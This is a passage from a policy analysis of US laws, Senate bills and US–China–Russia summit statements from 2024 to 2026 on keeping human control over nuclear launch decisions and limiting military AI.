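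McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council staff, called the agreement "sensible and important" but doubted that it could be a model for others. He argued that nuclear launch is probably the one military decision where both governments would willingly forgo AI, and that China would be less willing to accept an agreement that slowed its AI development.

The case for the affirmation is that it was hard to get. China had never made such a statement before (MPR News, *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI*, 2024), and Sullivan said it took more than a year to negotiate. Even if China gave up no military option, it accepted some distance from Russia. Sullivan later called Lima "a breaking of the seal", and people in the AI industry have since urged similarly narrow deals on other risks.

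Both views seem correct but incomplete. The Lima affirmation probably didn't change how either country would launch a nuclear weapon, but it showed that China would endorse a shared principle on AI and nuclear risk. That matters mainly if later talks build on it. Sullivan had no assurances from the incoming Trump administration, and he said in 2026 that it had shown little interest in continuing the AI dialogue until that spring.

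The Senate had no formal say, because a President can make or abandon a statement like this alone. A treaty would have gone to the Foreign Relations Committee. Before the meeting, Sullivan had cited Trump's choice of committee member Marco Rubio of Florida for secretary of state as a reason to expect some continuity on China. He was referring to Rubio's general focus on the Chinese challenge, not to AI.

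### Section 1638, line by line

In early December 2024 the House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed that month. The act's clause on AI and nuclear weapons, U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, concerns how people carry out a decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* described the clause as the policy that Biden and Xi had agreed on in Lima, but that policy concerns the decision itself.

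The section begins with encouragement. In a sense of Congress, which is only an opinion, lawmakers found that "considered use" of AI offers opportunities to:

- strengthen the security of strategic communications and early warning networks;
- make planning more efficient, so as to reduce the risk of collateral damage; and
- improve computer models of how weapons function, in support of stockpile stewardship, the work of keeping warheads safe and reliable.

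AI could most easily shape a President's choice, without making it, through early warning and planning. It is unclear whether strengthening the "security" of warning networks means only protecting them from hackers or also having AI interpret what the sensors detect. A second finding urges "particular care" that AI does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise, which also sounds more like a worry about sabotage than about bad advice.

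Then comes the statement of policy. The use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and Congress named three ways in which it might:

1. **Through the functionality of weapons systems.** An AI component that made a missile or warhead less safe or less reliable would be an example.
2. **Through the validation of communications from command authorities.** Crews have to be able to tell a real launch order from a forged or garbled one. Software that accepted a fake order would defeat the codes that authenticate the President.
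3. **Through the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President"** on the use of nuclear weapons.

Congress did not define "positive human actions". The natural meaning is that people must act deliberately for a launch to go ahead, such as by confirming an order or turning a key. A computer that launched unless somebody stopped it would not meet that requirement. On that reading, an automatic retaliation system that fired without any action by a crew would violate the policy, even if a President had switched it on beforehand and people had chosen every target years earlier. The funding ban in the 2023 bill was weaker on this point, because it depended on the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapons system.

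The phrase constrains the decision itself much less, because it applies only to the "execution of decisions by the President". Like the 2023 bill, it would allow a launch that a President ordered because of a false AI warning, as long as crews carried out the order by hand. The House version of the act used the broader phrase "human in the loop", which the enacted section omits.

Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, makes the fullest claim of credit. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the group says it led a coalition of former defense officials, AI safety researchers and arms control experts, and worked with the offices of both Armed Services Committees. It names Edward Markey, Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat in the House, as the measure's champions in Congress. This is an advocate's account of its own success, and it goes further than the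 section's text when it says that the section keeps final authorization "firmly under human control". But its account of working with the Armed Services Committees is plausible, because they write the bill that included the clause.

Encode also called Section 1638 the first law on AI in nuclear weapons systems. The section is much weaker than the funding prohibition in the 2023 bill would have been. Its operative word is "should", and it does not cut off funds or require a report or certification. It covers more kinds of AI than the bill did, but an official who ignored it would not be violating a prohibition.

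The statute's main advantage over the October framework and the Lima affirmation is that a President cannot withdraw it. It remains declared U.S. policy until Congress changes it, and members can hold officials to it in hearings. An officer who objected to automating part of the launch process could also cite it, though only as a statement of policy.

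## New bills and new summits, 2025 to 2026

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, Section 1638 remained US policy. The Biden administration's other commitments to human control, including those in the 2022 posture review and the October 2024 framework, would last only if Trump chose to keep them.

Limited evidence suggests that the Pentagon still requires a person to decide on a nuclear launch. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed a ban on AI-based decisions to launch a nuclear strike. The Pentagon insisted that it already complied with the limits she wanted, according to Newswav. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, also reports that Pentagon policy already bars removing humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons. Both accounts are secondhand. They are decent evidence that the requirement remains, but they do not settle whether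 the October 2024 framework, which also covered actions that inform the decision, is still in force.

The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 made permanent a requirement to deploy at least 400 intercontinental ballistic missiles and barred the Air Force from keeping fewer than 450 launch facilities, according to FAS's *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. These provisions indirectly affect the President's launch decision. An enemy could destroy the missiles in their silos, so a President who receives a warning has less time to decide whether to launch them than other nuclear weapons.

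### The senators' bills

The push for new AI rules in 2026 came mostly from disputes over conventional war and surveillance. Talks between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had broken down over autonomous weapons, and the military's use of AI had grown quickly in the war with Iran. Several senators responded with bills that covered autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and nuclear launch together.

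Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would prohibit using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. Her office's summary, *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), argues that some decisions must stay with people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". On that view, the ban should remain even if AI became better than officers at judging warnings. The summary also argues that the launch decision should remain "solely" with the Commander in Chief, which endorses the President's sole authority that Edward Markey has spent years trying to limit.

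Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, went further on June 2 with a bill that her office describes as an "absolute prohibition" on using AI to select nuclear targets or execute a launch. Banning AI from selecting targets would cover the case that the 2023 bill handled worst, in which a program draws up a target list and an officer approves it without reading it.

Her *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) also creates a class of "high-consequence" AI. Before the Pentagon deployed such a system, a senior official would have to determine in writing that the department had:

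- tested it under realistic conditions;
- documented its known failure modes; and
- given operators clear procedures for overriding it.

The Secretary of Defense would normally have to notify the Armed Services Committees 15 days before the first deployment. In extraordinary circumstances, the Secretary could notify them up to 48 hours afterward.

These rules could cover AI that informs the President's decision, because the bill's definition of the class mentions nuclear command, control and communications. A testing requirement might catch faulty software that causes false alarms, which a launch ban does not address. But the bill requires the Secretary to designate only two nuclear uses as high-consequence: selecting targets, and executing a launch or detonation. Warning software would get the same scrutiny only if the Secretary chose to add it.

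No other lawmaker had joined Gillibrand's bill when she announced it, and she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the NDAA, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

On June 8, Chris Coons and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It bars the Secretary from using AI or other autonomy "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon" but does not cover nuclear targeting. The ban is a single line in a bill of more than 20 pages, most of which covers how the Pentagon should review and test autonomous weapons.

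Coons still sat on the Foreign Relations Committee, but that seat gave him no formal role in the bill. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Senator Coons's office, 2026) identifies Coons as the senior Democrat for defense appropriations and Reed as the senior Democrat on Armed Services. Reed's position mattered more because the Armed Services Committee was about to write the NDAA.

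### The Armed Services Committee's ban

The committee finished its draft on June 10, two days after Coons and Reed introduced their bill. The draft largely follows their text, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It also adopts much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, including the requirement that commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.

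The Republican majority accepted the AI rules into the base text, the draft that committee members then amend. Slotkin told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, that limits on AI would not have made it into the base text if they had been controversial. This acceptance was a change from 2023, when Markey's bill had no Republican sponsor in the Senate.

The nuclear ban is in Section 1647 of the committee's bill, S. 4784. As printed in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the section forbids the Secretary to use autonomy or AI for several purposes, "except as may be provided in another statute". The first is:

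> For the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon.

On launches, this section is stronger than the 2023 bill. It forbids the act itself, not just spending money on it. It also covers "autonomy", which it defines to include any capability that makes an action automatic. Even a simple sensor that triggered a launch would count as autonomy, so the argument that the 2023 bill exempted a computer firing a preset plan would be much harder to make here. The word "detonation", which Coons and Reed had not used, makes it clearer that the ban covers weapons other than missiles, such as bombs.

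The committee's text is weaker on targeting. It has no equivalent of the 2023 bill's limits on autonomous targeting or of Gillibrand's broader ban. Its general rules on testing and human judgment cover AI that helps validate targets in "lethal targeting engagements". However, they would require a review of the software, not forbid its use, and a nuclear war plan drawn up years in advance may not count as an engagement.

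The section also does little about false warnings. It requires realistic testing and a database of failures and near misses, modeled on aviation safety reporting, and an AI early-warning system would benefit from both. But the section covers only lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting, and warning software does not clearly fit either category.

### How the ban could fail

Suppose a President switched on an automatic retaliation system and then lost contact with the military, and the system fired after sensors detected nuclear explosions. Under the natural reading of Section 1647, the machine made the decision to initiate the launch, which would be illegal. A government lawyer could argue that the President had made the decision in advance. The 2023 bill dealt with this argument better because it required human control of the *time* of use, but the committee did not include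 that requirement. Section 1638's call for positive human actions would help, but it isn't binding.

An emergency clause creates another loophole. It says nothing in the section prevents the "rapid development and deployment" of military AI in a national security crisis, conflict or war, and almost any nuclear launch would happen in those conditions. The clause protects only the "lawful use" of military capabilities, so it probably does not permit a machine to make the launch decision. But it could let the Pentagon install a system capable of making that decision, with the legal ban on using it as the only remaining safeguard.

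The same clause describes the section as "temporary in nature" until the technology matures enough to need less direct oversight. It sets no end date, but its justification still differs from Slotkin's. Improvements in AI would weaken the case for a ban based on the unreliability of today's systems, but not the case for one based on the principle that the decision belongs to people.

The committee seems to have added both the emergency clause and the limits on what the section covers, since the Coons–Reed bill has nothing between its annual report provision and its definitions. Some arms control experts were already worried about workarounds in the senators' own bills, and told Responsible Statecraft that these could make the legislation ineffective.

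Congress can always override one law with another, so the exception for "another statute" would matter mainly if lawyers could read an existing statute as permission.

### From committee text to law

The committee sent S. 4784 to the full Senate on June 15. The House version of the NDAA came out of committee the same day, according to Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The full House passed it in July by 216 votes to 212, largely on party lines, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*.

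The Senate moved more slowly. The latest action BillTrack50 lists for the Senate bill is from July 23, when a motion to begin debate was withdrawn. Even after committee approval, the ban becomes law only if both chambers pass the same text and the President signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

House and Senate negotiators can change a great deal at that stage. In 2024 the House version declared a policy of keeping a "human in the loop", but the final act used the narrower phrase about positive human actions. The Senate's launch ban would be especially easy to drop if the House bill had no matching clause, because only Senate negotiators would be asking for it.

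The House showed some bipartisan interest. On July 17 Don Beyer, an original sponsor of the 2023 launch bill, introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act with Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, and Sara Jacobs. *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from Jacobs's office, describes a rule that commanders and operators must keep appropriate human judgment over lethal force. The sponsors were concerned about a machine choosing to kill a person on its own, although nuclear weapons are also lethal. The bill was separate from the NDAA.

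Standalone bills expire when this Congress ends in January 2027. Republicans lost control of Congress in the November elections, so sponsors who reintroduce their bills may get hearings more easily.

### The Washington summit

Trump hosted Xi in Washington for three days in September 2026. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts, which match closely. The White House uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's name for AI, while China's State Council uses "AI". The White House expected the next exchange "by" November, and the State Council "in" November.

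Neither quoted passage mentions nuclear weapons or human control, but the channel might still help with a danger that launch bans do not address. If an AI system in one country unexpectedly disrupted the other's satellites, officers there might suspect the start of an attack. A quick explanation could keep that suspicion from reaching their leader as a warning, if their government believed it. The quoted passages do not define an "incident", so it is unclear whether either side would use the channel for a military system.

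The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In 2024, China gave no substantive answer to an American proposal for a crisis hotline, so even an agreement to move faster was some progress. CBS reported no major breakthroughs at the summit.

### Shenzhen and the wider promise

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, China. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

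Bessent's description is much wider in scope than the Lima statement, in which Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. He did not name nuclear weapons in the quoted remarks, but "major" military action implies nuclear strikes as well as large conventional operations. He did not define "major", and at another point he spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes.

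The standard Bessent described is weaker than the one from Lima, where the word was "control". He said that humans should be "involved" and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. An officer who approves a computer's recommendation without understanding it is involved but arguably does not control the decision. The phrase "decisions that SI makes" also implies that the machine decides.

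Bessent's account is also weaker evidence than the Lima readouts, which came from both governments and closely matched. Bessent was one American official speaking on television about a private conversation. Trump's description was vaguer. He said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). That is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm its details.

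If China accepted a rule for all major military actions, it would be a bigger concession than the one it made in Lima. It would also count against McGuire's view that nuclear launch was probably the only military decision where both governments would give up AI. But a promise of mere human "involvement" would restrict either military very little, because it would still allow heavy use of AI in planning and targeting.

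### The three-power declaration

Russian President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on November 19 for the first summit of its kind. In a joint declaration, the three leaders promised talks on lowering nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). They also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a line Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985.

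Neither the association nor Reuters reports any mention of AI in the declaration. Its other main subjects were reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. Bessent's understanding on military AI came from the separate talks between Trump and Xi, so these accounts show no Russian commitment to human control of launch decisions. That gap is serious because Russia reportedly still has its Perimeter retaliation system.

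The declaration gives no timetable for the nuclear dialogue and no steps for limiting arsenals or managing risks. Putin said afterward that it did not set ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply. The 1985 line has also been a poor predictor of restraint. The five recognized nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Even so, the three governments had very little contact on nuclear arms to build on. China and the United States had last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023, after which China declined to continue, citing US arms transfers to Taiwan. Washington had broken off its strategic stability talks with Moscow because of the war in Ukraine. The Arms Control Association also noted that Xi's remarks before the summit did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts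 before it joins arms control talks. Xi may have meant this as a signal, or he may just have been tactful as the summit's host.

A three-way dialogue would be an obvious place to raise AI in nuclear command, since each country worries about how quickly the others could strike. But someone would have to put it on the agenda, and trade may take priority. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Reuters expects them to discuss tariff cuts and the future of their tariff truce.
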